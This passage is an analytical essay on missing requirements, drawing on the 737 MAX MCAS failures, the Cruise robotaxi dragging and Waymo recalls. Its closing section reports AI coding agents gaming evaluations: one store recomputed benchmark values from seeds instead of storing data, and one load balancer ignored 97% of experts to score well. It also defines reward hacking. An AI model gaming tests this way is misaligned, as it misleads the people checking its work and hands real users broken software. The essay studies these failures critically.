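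Boeing's remedy was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a function in the flight control computer. It moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, which tilts to adjust the aircraft's pitch. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the original version in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019):

1. MCAS was active when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps fully retracted.
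2. It compared the reading from an angle-of-attack sensor with a threshold that depended on the aircraft's speed.
3. If the reading was above the threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser to push the nose down. Once the reading fell below the threshold, it moved the stabiliser back.
4. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels. If they did so and the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

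The aircraft had a sensor on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time.

Pilots normally move the stabiliser to trim the aircraft, so that it holds its pitch without constant pressure on the column. MCAS moved it to make the column feel right. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, considered this a new use of the stabiliser. The panel thought that if the FAA's specialists had fully understood it, they would probably have asked for a separate analysis. That analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that pilots move with the column.

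### The extension to low speed

The first version of MCAS activated only at high speed. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably in low-speed stalls, and in March 2016 Boeing decided to extend MCAS to prevent this. At low speed, air pushes less hard on the stabiliser, so the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. Boeing therefore raised the maximum distance MCAS could move it in one activation from about 0.6 degrees to about 2.5. The panel's chairman wrote that MCAS had evolved from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

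When a specification changes, somebody has to go through the satisfaction argument again. The Joint Authorities Technical Review compared successive revisions of the software requirements with the safety documents. Boeing had analysed the effects of failures for Revision C, which covered only high speeds. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The panel found no documented analysis of risks or failures in MCAS after Revision C. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case and that adding low speeds therefore did not require a new assessment.

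According to the NTSB, pilots tried the revised function in a motion simulator, and Boeing concluded that the hazard was no more serious than before. But that conclusion still depended on how pilots would respond.

The failure analysis had another weakness. For the angle-of-attack sensors, Boeing had examined only the worst combination, in which one sensor stops working and the other gives a false reading. Boeing already considered that combination catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. But analysing the worst case does not cover a lesser failure that happens more often. To use invented numbers, suppose each sensor fails on one flight in 100,000, independently of the other. Both will fail on one flight in ten billion, which may be rare enough to accept even if the result is a crash, but at least one will fail on about one flight in 50,000. Because MCAS meant that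 a single false reading could also move the stabiliser, Boeing needed to analyse single failures as well.

The panel also found that Boeing had reused assumptions from earlier aircraft about how crews respond to false angle-of-attack readings, without formally validating them. MCAS had made those assumptions invalid in some conditions. Boeing recorded such assumptions in "coordination sheets" rather than in its requirements database, so an engineer who changed a requirement would not see the assumptions that went with it.

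The House committee found that Boeing staff raised concerns in 2015 about the reliance on one sensor, and in 2016 about false readings and repeated activation. Their colleagues did not investigate these concerns thoroughly, and dismissed some of them.

### Four seconds to respond

Boeing classed unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, meaning that it might reduce the pilots' control or add to their workload. The more severe classes, "hazardous" and "catastrophic", would have brought stricter design requirements. The lower classification relied on Boeing's assumption that pilots would readily recognise an unintended movement and could counter it by flying normally, without exceptional skill or strength. Boeing also assumed that they would immediately retrim the aircraft to relieve the force on the column, and would follow memorised procedures. It made the same assumptions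 for all its models, and FAA guidance allowed them.

FAA guidance for test flights often allows one second for a pilot to recognise a failure and three more to react. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that manufacturers seem to use these figures as a prediction of what airline pilots will do. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move

4 × 0.27 ≈ 1.1 degrees

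which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. If the pilot did nothing, MCAS would go on to its limit of about 2.5 degrees. The pilots' own switches moved the stabiliser at only 0.2 degrees per second with the flaps up, so undoing a full activation would take more than 12 seconds.

The panel could find no studies that supported the figures in the guidance. The three-second reaction time dates from decades ago, when crews monitored their autopilots constantly. A NASA study of airline pilots found much longer reaction times, even for events the pilots expected. Test pilots also know which failure is coming, unlike an airline crew on an ordinary flight.

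Boeing treated repeated MCAS activations as no worse than one because it assumed that the crew would fully retrim the aircraft each time. But if MCAS moves the stabiliser 2.5 degrees and the pilots restore only 2, each cycle leaves the aircraft another half a degree out of trim. After five cycles it is 2.5 degrees out, as much as if the pilots had left one whole activation uncorrected.

Boeing tested the assumptions about pilots in an engineering simulator. Its engineers moved the stabiliser at the rate and for the time that MCAS would. The pilots saw the trim wheel turning, felt the column grow heavier and noticed the nose going down. Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to evaluate the response to an unintended activation regardless of the cause, so the tests did not include a failed sensor.

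This approach has some logic because the stabiliser moves the same way whatever the cause, but the cause affects what else happens in the cockpit. A false angle-of-attack reading also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and produces alerts that the two sides' airspeed and altitude readings disagree. Pilots with a failed sensor would therefore have several problems to recognise, each with its own possible explanation and checklist, whereas the pilots in the simulator had only one. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how these alerts would affect pilots' responses.

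In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". The House committee found that Boeing never told the FAA, airlines or their pilots about this result. Boeing had reason to find out how often crews would respond this slowly, which a single test could not show, before relying on a quick response as the safeguard.

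Boeing also made MCAS harder for pilots to recognise. On 30 March 2016, hours after senior managers approved the redesign, the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' operating manual, and the FAA agreed. The panel found that the FAA group that assessed training did not fully understand MCAS and so could not judge what pilots needed to learn. Boeing had assumed that MAX pilots would have experience flying the 737 NG, although some airlines bought the MAX as their first 737.

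### The two accidents

Lion Air Flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018. Its left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one throughout the flight. As the aircraft lifted off, the captain's stick shaker started, and the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides differed. When the pilots retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. They trimmed it back up, and about five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again.

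The pilots then extended the flaps for almost two minutes. After they retracted the flaps, MCAS moved the stabiliser more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered each movement but did not fully undo the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. All 189 people on board died.

Shortly after Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 took off on 10 March 2019, the left sensor's reading rose to 74.5 degrees, 59.2 degrees above the right sensor's. MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds, and the captain only partly reversed the movement. After a second activation, the pilots apparently used the cutout switches, which disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. This stopped MCAS but left the aircraft out of trim. The pilots could now correct the trim only by turning a wheel by hand, which takes more force the faster the aircraft flies and the further it is out of trim.

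About 32 seconds before the crash, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests that someone had switched the motor back on. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died.

MCAS followed its specification on both flights, but it received false sensor readings and had no means of checking one sensor against the other. At Warsaw, by contrast, the A320's sensors had correctly detected an uncompressed landing gear leg. Boeing had concluded that pilots would recognise continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser, a failure for which they had a procedure. But MCAS stopped whenever the pilots trimmed against it, then started again, so the failure did not look quite as Boeing had expected.

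### Maintenance, pilots and Boeing's redesign

Euronews (2019) reported that Indonesian investigators blamed a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems. According to a summary of KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), the aircraft had the same trouble on its previous flight, after mechanics had installed a faulty angle-of-attack sensor. The crew's record of the defects was incomplete, and nobody fixed the cause. The captain had told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude disagreements and a warning light, but the NTSB's account of what the captain reported does not mention the stick shaker or the automatic trim.

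That earlier crew survived by using the cutout switches and trimming by hand, but MCAS had activated several times before they noticed the pattern, and the captain turned the trim motor back on once before turning it off for good. The NTSB found that the crews' responses on all three flights differed from each other and from what Boeing had assumed.

Investigators disagreed more sharply over the Ethiopian pilots. Ethiopia's final report, published in December 2022, concentrated on Boeing. The NTSB and its French counterpart, the BEA, complained that it did not adequately cover the crew's performance, according to AINonline's *French BEA Concurs with NTSB on Gaps in ET Max Crash Report* (2023). The NTSB also pointed out that Boeing had given every MAX operator information about MCAS four months before the accident. The FAA had issued a directive in November 2018 telling pilots to use the cutout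 switches and leave them off. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that some of those involved in the investigation think the pilots' performance played an even greater part than the mistakes in design and certification.

The dispute matters for training and for deciding who was responsible, but it does not make the assumption true. Boeing's hazard classification depended on the prediction that pilots would follow the procedure. If a crew fails to follow it, that prediction is false, even if the instruction was reasonable and the crew was at fault.

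Boeing could say it followed the rules, and the NTSB agrees that the company's assumptions were consistent with them. The House committee saw the crashes of a compliant aircraft as evidence that the regulatory system needed repair.

Boeing's redesign addressed three problems that the FAA (2022) later listed in its review: MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and how far it could move the stabiliser. Boeing says that with the flaps retracted, the new version does not activate if the two sensors differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and it can never move the stabiliser further than pilots can counter by pulling the column. Safety now depends much less on pilots reacting quickly and more on the two sensors not giving similar false readings at the same time.

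### An alert that worked only with an optional extra

The MAX had another fault, separate from MCAS. Boeing intended every aircraft to have an "AOA Disagree" alert, which would appear when the two angle-of-attack sensors differed by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. But the software showed the alert only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack dial, and fewer than 20% of the aircraft Boeing delivered before the Lion Air accident had one.

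The House committee traced the fault through Boeing's dealings with its supplier, Rockwell Collins. In January 2014, Boeing required the alert to depend on the dial. Collins later noticed that the written requirements did not mention this link and asked for clarification. In November, Boeing decided that the alert should work without the dial, and Collins delivered software that met this requirement in early 2015.

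Then Boeing found a different problem. The alert could appear at the same time as a flag showing that one side had no valid reading, when there was nothing meaningful to compare. Collins fixed this in July 2015 by making the software check that the dial was on display before it showed the alert. The condition became:

alert appears ⇔ sensors disagree **and** dial is on display

On an aircraft without the dial, the second part is always false. Boeing tested the new version, confirmed that it had solved the problem with the flag, and accepted it. Testing it on an aircraft without the dial would have shown that the alert no longer met its requirement.

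Boeing discovered the mistake in August 2017 and put off the repair until 2020. *Boeing Records (First Set)*, which the committee published, includes emails from October 2017 in which employees discussed whether to tell pilots. One blamed "a coding error", which leaves out Boeing's changes to the requirement and its acceptance of the fix. A colleague wanted to send a bulletin to tell crews what they might be missing. Others decided against it, reasoning that the fault did not threaten safety and that there was nothing specific for pilots to do. The emails list the effects of a sensor disagreement, such as the stick shaker and wrong airspeeds, but not the automatic nose-down trim.

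Boeing has maintained that the alert was never a safety feature. Engineering News' *Boeing did not disclose 737 MAX alert issue to FAA* reported that an FAA panel rated the fault "low risk", but that the agency criticised Boeing for being slow to disclose it. Boeing told the FAA only after the Lion Air accident.

One more alert might not have helped pilots who already had too many, but it could have been more useful to mechanics. On the flight before the accident, the sensors differed by about 20 degrees for long enough that a working alert would have appeared and pointed directly to the part that needed replacing. Lion Air's manual described the alert as if it worked, so anyone who relied on the manual could have taken the absence of an alert as a sign that the sensors agreed.

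### Several kinds of failure in one accident

The causes fall under different kinds of failure, and some could go under more than one.

| What happened | Kind of failure |
|---|---|
| Flight tests showed that the aircraft needed MCAS at low speed | Emergent requirement, which Boeing found and met |
| Boeing did not redo the failure analysis for the low-speed version | Missed verification: does the new specification still yield the requirement? |
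| Boeing expected pilots to respond correctly within seconds, despite other alerts | Misread environment |
| One false reading could make MCAS activate repeatedly | Design that did not satisfy its requirements |
| Pilots and FAA staff knew too little about what MCAS could do | Interface gap |
| Collins disabled the alert while fixing something else, and Boeing accepted the change | Verification failure, after Boeing had changed the requirement |
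| Lion Air flew with a faulty sensor after an incomplete defect record | Maintenance fault and interface gap |

None of these problems was a wrong goal. Boeing's own requirements called for MCAS to have no "objectionable interaction with the piloting of the airplane" and not to interfere with recovery from a dive. The House committee found that MCAS violated both requirements.

The single sensor is the hardest cause to separate from the others, because this design flaw followed in part from a false assumption about pilots. Boeing expected them to intervene, so it classed the hazard as "major", and it accepted a single sensor partly because of that classification. An engineer who checked the design only against the requirements for a "major" hazard could have approved it.

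The second accident suggests which causes mattered most. By then airlines had information about MCAS, and the NTSB thinks a bird probably knocked off the sensor's vane, which would rule out a maintenance fault like Lion Air's. But the software and its dependence on the pilots had not changed, and a false reading from one sensor again led to a crash.

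## Driverless cars: requirements nobody had written

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then moved off with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. The car belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and had nobody on board. It had no broken parts, whereas the 737 MAX crashes began with false readings from a sensor.

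Cruise commissioned a report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis from the engineering consultancy Exponent. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their timelines. Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. Koopman says engineers must then look for "functional insufficiencies", where the parts work as designed but the design cannot cope with the situation. He also advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

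### The collision, second by second

The Cruise car and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross on the far side of the intersection, against her signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and then stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and knocked her into the path of the Cruise car. The Nissan's driver fled.

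The times below count from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

| Seconds | Event | Cruise car's speed | What the software inferred or did |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | She enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph | Predicts that she will be out of the way in time, and keeps accelerating |
| −5.3 | She leaves the car's lane | 13.5 mph | Keeps accelerating |
| −4.8 | She and the Nissan are on course to collide | rising | Predicts both paths, but does not consider a collision between them |
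| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph | Holds its speed, and within a second stops tracking her reliably |
| −0.78 | She enters the car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph | Does not brake |
| −0.25 | She is just in front of the car | 19.1 mph | Detects that something occupies the space ahead, and commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her | 18.6 mph | Classifies the collision as a side impact |
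| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her | falling | |
| 1.78 | The car stops | 0 | |
| 1.83 | The car moves off, dragging her | up to 7.7 mph | Starts pulling over to the roadside |
| 5.8 | Her legs make a wheel slip | falling | Detects the slip and slows to a stop |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good | 0 | Has still not identified a person underneath |

Exponent calculated that the car would have missed her if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. The arithmetic is easy to check. A speed of 18.4 mph is 27 feet per second, and stopping from that speed in 21.5 feet takes a deceleration of

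27² ÷ (2 × 21.5) ≈ 17 feet per second squared

or about half the acceleration of gravity. Brakes on a dry road can do better than that, which leaves some time for the system to react.

The car also had earlier reasons to slow down. It gained 8 mph during the 2.6 seconds she was crossing its lane, because the software predicted with high confidence that she would be gone. At least one relevant requirement was already written down. California's vehicle code requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or otherwise take care, and Koopman thinks the car may have broken it by speeding up.

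Cruise staff called it "unrealistic" to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such an impact, and one used the phrase "insane hypothetical". Cruise could still have required the car to slow down when somebody is standing in the next lane with another car heading towards them. Writing that requirement would not have involved predicting the exact sequence of events, which was certainly improbable, or where the person would land.

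### The misread impact and the missing rule

The first collision injured her, and the dragging made the injuries much worse. After a collision, Cruise's software either pulled the car out of traffic or kept it where it was. The choice depended on factors such as who else was involved, which part of the car took the impact and how severe it seemed, according to Cruise's recall filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, 2023). On 2 October the software classified a frontal collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over.

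The industry calls the result of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition", which means only that the car has come to a stable stop. Stranded robotaxis had blocked San Francisco streets that summer, and Koopman suspects that the criticism encouraged Cruise to make its cars clear the road quickly.

The requirement, R, is that the car does not move while somebody may be underneath it. Under the specification, S, the car pulls over after certain side impacts. S guarantees R only if every collision that the software classifies as a side impact really is one, and if a side impact never leaves anyone under the car. The first assumption was false that evening, and the second looks doubtful, since a cyclist who falls against the side of a car could end up in front of its rear wheels.

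Better perception alone would probably have prevented the dragging. Cruise updated its collision detection software and told NHTSA that with the update the car would have stayed still. But it is hard for a car to detect a person underneath it. The car's body hid the pedestrian from much of the lidar, the laser sensors that measure distance. A side camera had her feet and lower legs in view throughout, and the software detected them briefly but did not recognise what they were. Cruise's filing says the problem arises with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground", but the remote staff who watched the video saw her land on the bonnet first. A fix that covered only people lying on the road could miss someone who ended up under the car another way.

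A new rule alone would have prevented the dragging if it had been worded "After any collision that may involve a person, stay still until a human has checked." It would have applied even with the impact misclassified, because the software had detected a collision and braked on the presumption that the object might be a person. The rule "Do not move with a pedestrian under the car" would have changed nothing, because the software had not identified a pedestrian under the car. Koopman's *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) recommends waiting for remote confirmation. The car moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping. The wait could have been short, because remote staff in Arizona had a video and audio connection to the car within five seconds of the impact.

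Either fix alone would therefore probably have stopped the dragging that evening, but the car would already have hit her and run over her. The rule would protect people in more situations than the perception fix, since it works even when the software is wrong about what it hit. It also adds the domain assumption that the person checking can see enough and will answer correctly. Exponent also found that the software was wrong about where the car itself was, which helped set the car moving again, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

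The remote staff, who were contractors, seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately. But Cruise's incident team at first recorded a "minor" collision, and the first message telling them plainly what had happened appeared at 3:45 the next morning. This looks like a gap in the interface between the contractors and the incident team. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise acknowledges that one stated reason was its failure to disclose the dragging to officials.

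### Waymo's cars and school buses

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, now runs driverless taxis in 15 American cities. Between December 2025 and November 2026 it issued recalls over school buses, floods, freeway construction and police hand signals. Waymo owns the cars, so a recall usually means a software update or a limit on where they drive.

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began to slow or stop for such buses and then drive past them. Waymo's filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), attributes this to another rule in the software, which prohibited getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. While a car waited for a bus, the software sometimes determined that the car was impeding the bus and should move.

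Both rules were reasonable, and they had coexisted for some time without this trouble. After a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do, the software began to classify cars as impeding school buses when they were correctly waiting for them. The missing requirement was that staying stopped for a school bus takes priority over keeping out of its way. Earlier versions could do without it because the two rules had seldom or never conflicted. Boeing had a similar problem when it extended MCAS to low speeds, because a change to one part of the system invalidated earlier reasoning about another.

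Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email to the company from Tanya Topka of NHTSA (2025), cited 19 incidents counted by the school district in Austin, Texas. The district had asked Waymo to stop driving at the times when children were getting on and off buses.

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus that was loading children. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. These details come from the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), and the investigation is still open.

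This incident had a different cause from those in the recall. The car stayed stopped until a person gave it a wrong answer. If the assistant took "active signals" to mean something other than what the designers meant, that was an interface gap. If the assistant misread the picture, the designers had relied on a false assumption about people, as Boeing did with its pilots. Asking a human before moving would have kept Cruise's car still, but that remedy depends on the same assumption.

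### Floods, hand signals and closed freeway lanes

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that its cars might slow but not stop for such water on faster roads. The sensors had worked, but the software lacked an adequate rule for responding to what they detected. While Waymo worked on a permanent fix, it kept its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was likely. In terms of the satisfaction argument, Waymo left S unchanged for the time being and restricted the environment so that D would be true more often.

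A Waymo recall in November followed a collision at an intersection where an officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). A human driver would normally keep obeying an instruction to stop when a lorry passes in front of the person who gave it. Waymo's software apparently did not, much as Cruise's had lost track of a pedestrian who was still a few feet away.

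Waymo's problem with freeway construction zones lasted longest. On two days in April 2026, its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed the problem to the cars wrongly giving priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone".

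The "and/or" covers two different failures. A car may misread its environment and not recognise a construction zone. Or it may recognise the zone but enter it to avoid something else because, like the cars that drove past school buses, it lacks a correct ranking of hazards. Waymo's update addressed both failures and made cars slow down whenever they might be in a construction zone. Freeway driving resumed on 25 June.

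Waymo counted eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, as Rivers reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). The three on 9 November involved a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately holding back traffic, and drove briefly onto the shoulder. The software may have treated the patrol cars as slow vehicles to overtake, but neither Waymo nor the state has said so.

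California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November after incidents involving closed lanes. Its spokesman told KQED, in *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026), that the incidents were an "imminent hazard to public safety" and had happened after corrective actions for earlier incidents in May. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets. It reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents and is still working on a remedy.

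In most of these cases, engineers already knew the basic rule, such as stopping for school buses or keeping out of closed lanes. But they had not adequately specified which rule should take priority when two conflict, or how a car should recognise that a rule applies. Similarly, most of the new requirements that JPL's engineers identified while spacecraft were in flight came from a better understanding of the conditions.

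### Learning on public roads

Waymo can reply that a system for the open world has to improve this way. Nobody can list every situation a car will meet, so a company should watch its fleet and correct the problems it finds. Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, made a version of this argument when the company announced the school bus recall. He said in a statement to The Robot Report that Waymo's cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers did, and that high standards also meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better".

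One advantage of driverless cars is that a mistake by one car can lead to a fix for the whole fleet. The first known school bus incident, on 22 September 2025, did not lead to a citation, but Waymo detected it through its own monitoring, and the whole fleet had the fix eight weeks later. Human drivers do not learn from one another's mistakes that way. Five other vehicles also passed the bus that the Waymo car passed in Austin in January, and a software update cannot correct their drivers.

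But the argument assumes that early incidents are mild enough to learn from and that the lessons last. The early school bus incidents hurt nobody, but the first clear sign of Cruise's problem was a woman under a car. Whether Waymo's lessons last is also in dispute. In November 2026 NHTSA began reviewing whether the school bus fix was adequate, noting that most of the reported incidents had happened after the fix was complete, as Coglianese reported in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

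That most of the incidents came after the fix is weaker evidence against it than it seems. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, and the period since has included about nine months of school. Even if the fix had cut monthly incidents by two-thirds, more would still have come after it than before. Some of the later incidents, such as the one involving the remote assistant, also had other causes. The freeway incidents are harder to excuse because construction zones are an ordinary part of freeway driving, Waymo had seen this failure in two states, and it had already released a fix aimed at it.

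### What a crash rate can show

In September 2026, Waymo announced that its cars had been in 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, a reduction of 82%. These figures imply about 1,026 injury crashes for human drivers and 185 for Waymo. Loupia (2026) reports in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* that the comparison covers 271 million driverless miles and that the result depends on the method.

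Independent evidence supports this. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, as TechSpot reported in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The study covered about 50 million miles. The reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026).

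These figures include any injury crashes caused by missing requirements. So even if missing requirements had caused all of Waymo's roughly 185 injury crashes, they would have done far less harm over those miles than human drivers' ordinary mistakes. This comparison should weigh heavily in judging whether replacing human drivers with Waymo's cars has reduced injuries so far.

The crash rate is much less useful for finding out whether a particular requirement is missing. A car adds nothing to the rate if it drives past a school bus without hitting a child, or through a closed lane without hitting the workers. Rare hazards hardly affect the rate either. Cruise estimated that, without its software update, its cars might have had another collision as dangerous as the one in October 2023 about once every 10 to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after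 pedestrian crash*. Suppose a hidden fault in Waymo's cars caused injuries that often, in addition to their actual crashes.

| How often the hidden fault causes an injury crash | Extra crashes in 271 million miles | Waymo's reduction would become |
|---|---|---|
| Every 100 million miles | about 3 | 82% |
| Every 10 million miles | about 27 | 79% |

After the collision, Cruise's chief executive made the mistake of keeping the fleet running, calling the collision an "extremely rare event" and pointing to the company's overall safety record. A good record suggests that most of the driving is safe, but it doesn't make it safe to keep a rule that the company knows can make a car drag someone down the street, when it could suspend the rule or the fleet until it had a fix.

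An average also doesn't show who bears the remaining harm, which matters if it falls on a few people the designers overlooked, such as a wheelchair user blocked by a delivery robot. And it describes past driving. Waymo's figure came out before the autumn's closed-lane incidents and combines many software versions. An update introduced the school bus problem, so the cars' safe miles before August 2025 were little evidence of how the new version would respond to a stopped school bus.

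That would require knowing how often the cars illegally pass a stopped bus, per bus they meet, and how often human drivers do. Waymo's safety board looked at the rate for human drivers before deciding on the recall, but the company gave no such rate for its own cars in the filing.

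## Coding agents: programs that pass the tests and miss the purpose

Cruise and Waymo discovered missing rules when their cars met situations that nobody had planned for. Software teams now also discover missing rules while AI is writing the program. A coding agent, an AI system that writes and revises code by itself, can try many versions of a program and keep the one that scores best, but sometimes that version doesn't do its job.

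### A store that did not store its values

A key-value store is a simple database that saves each value under a key, such as an address under a customer number, and returns the value when a client asks for it. *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) describes Jitskit, a system in which AI agents write such stores from scratch, each for one particular use. People supply three cards describing the requirements, the hardware and the expected workload. One agent plans a design, another writes the code and a third comments on the results, usually for 50 rounds. Each version has to pass correctness tests, and its score is the number of operations it completes per second in a 30-second run.

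In an early Jitskit run, the score stayed flat for about 12 rounds and then rose about sixfold. The benchmark calculated each value from its key and a small seed, using a fixed rule. Jitskit's new program stored only a 16-byte seed for each key and recalculated the value whenever a client asked for it. The recalculated values matched what the benchmark had written, so the program passed. A human reviewer, surprised by the size of the gain, read the code and found a random-number generator in the part that handled reads.

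The trick saved memory. In the example specification that Liu and colleagues print, the store holds 250 million values of 100 bytes each, or 25 GB, with a memory budget of 8 GB. A store that keeps the actual values has to put most of them on a slower disk. Keeping a 16-byte seed for each value takes only 4 GB, so all the seeds fit in memory. But a real client's values do not follow the benchmark's rule, so the program would return the wrong data for them.

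### Intent, requirements and the world

Several of the same researchers built a general framework around this example. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, use six letters:

- **I** is the intent, what the people responsible for the system want it to do.
- **R** is the requirements they have written down.
- **W** is the real world in which the program will run.
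- **M** is the environment model, what the developers assume about that world, including the data they test with.
- **P** is the program.
- **E** is the evaluator, meaning the tests, reviews or proofs that accept or reject the program.

The agent revises P until

E(P, R, M) = pass

while R, M and E stay fixed. The requirement gap is the difference between I and R, and the model gap is the difference between W and M. There is an evaluation gap if E accepts a program that violates R under conditions that M includes, usually because the tests do not cover every case. These correspond roughly to Easterbrook's checks. The requirement gap belongs to the third and the model gap to the fourth, while the evaluation gap belongs to the first two.

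Liu and colleagues found problems in their finished stores that illustrate all three gaps. The stores paused all writing while they saved a recovery copy of the data. This is a requirement gap, because R allowed the pause but the operators of a live service would probably object to it. None of the stores reclaimed space from old data, a model gap that arose because a 30-second test ended before the space ran out. One store discarded a write if it had to search more than 64 slots for a place to put it, a case that a comment in the code called "extremely rare". This is best described as an evaluation gap, because the tests never exposed the lost data.

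Fixing one gap leaves the others open. A longer test would show that the stores run out of space, but R would still allow the pauses. A formal proof can close the evaluation gap because it covers every case in M. But the store that recalculated its values would still have passed, because every read returns the last value written as long as the values follow the benchmark's rule.

Krentsel and colleagues attribute the key-value failure to a requirement gap and a model gap. They argue that R did not require the store to keep arbitrary values and that M contained only predictable ones. The requirement gap is doubtful, because under the example requirement card a read must return the last value written, and the program violates that rule as soon as a client writes something unpredictable. With realistic test data, the existing requirement would have been enough to reject the program. Adding a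 sentence about arbitrary values without changing the data would have made no difference unless somebody also read the code. Liu and colleagues class the trick as overfitting to the test workload, not as a mismatch in the specification, although elsewhere they describe it as violating an unwritten rule.

Even classifying this failure as a model gap depends on what counts as M. The example workload card gives the size of the values but places no limits on their contents. If M is the card, then M includes unpredictable values and the failure is an evaluation gap, but if M is the data that the benchmark generated, the failure is a model gap. Krentsel and colleagues allow M to be implicit in the tests, which makes their classification possible but hard to check.

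### A requirement gap without a model gap

Load balancing is a cleaner example. Some language models contain many sub-networks, called experts, and send each piece of text to only a few of them. To balance the load, operators spread the experts across processors and copy the busiest ones. *Barbarians at the Gate* (2025) describes this task and measures balance as the average load on a processor divided by the highest load, so a perfect score is 1.

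Suppose four processors have loads of 40, 30, 20 and 10. Dividing the average load, 25, by the highest, 40, gives a score of about 0.63. A program that ignores most of the work and gives each processor a load of 10 scores 1. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, report that an AI-written program did much the same, balancing the load well by giving zero weight to 97% of the experts. The researchers corrected this by requiring at least one copy of every expert.

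Even if every request in the test data had come from a real user, a program would still have scored better by leaving out most of the experts. Krentsel and colleagues therefore think this failure can be explained without a model gap.

### Reward hacking and hallucination

Reward hacking means scoring well on a measure while defeating its purpose. Krentsel and colleagues use the term more narrowly, only for cases where search selects a program because unwanted behaviour improves its score through a requirement gap or a model gap. For example, an agent might remove the locks that stop two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. The program runs faster, and it passes because M includes no workload that would make the two parts clash. If a lock were missing by accident and its absence didn't improve the score, that would be an ordinary bug.

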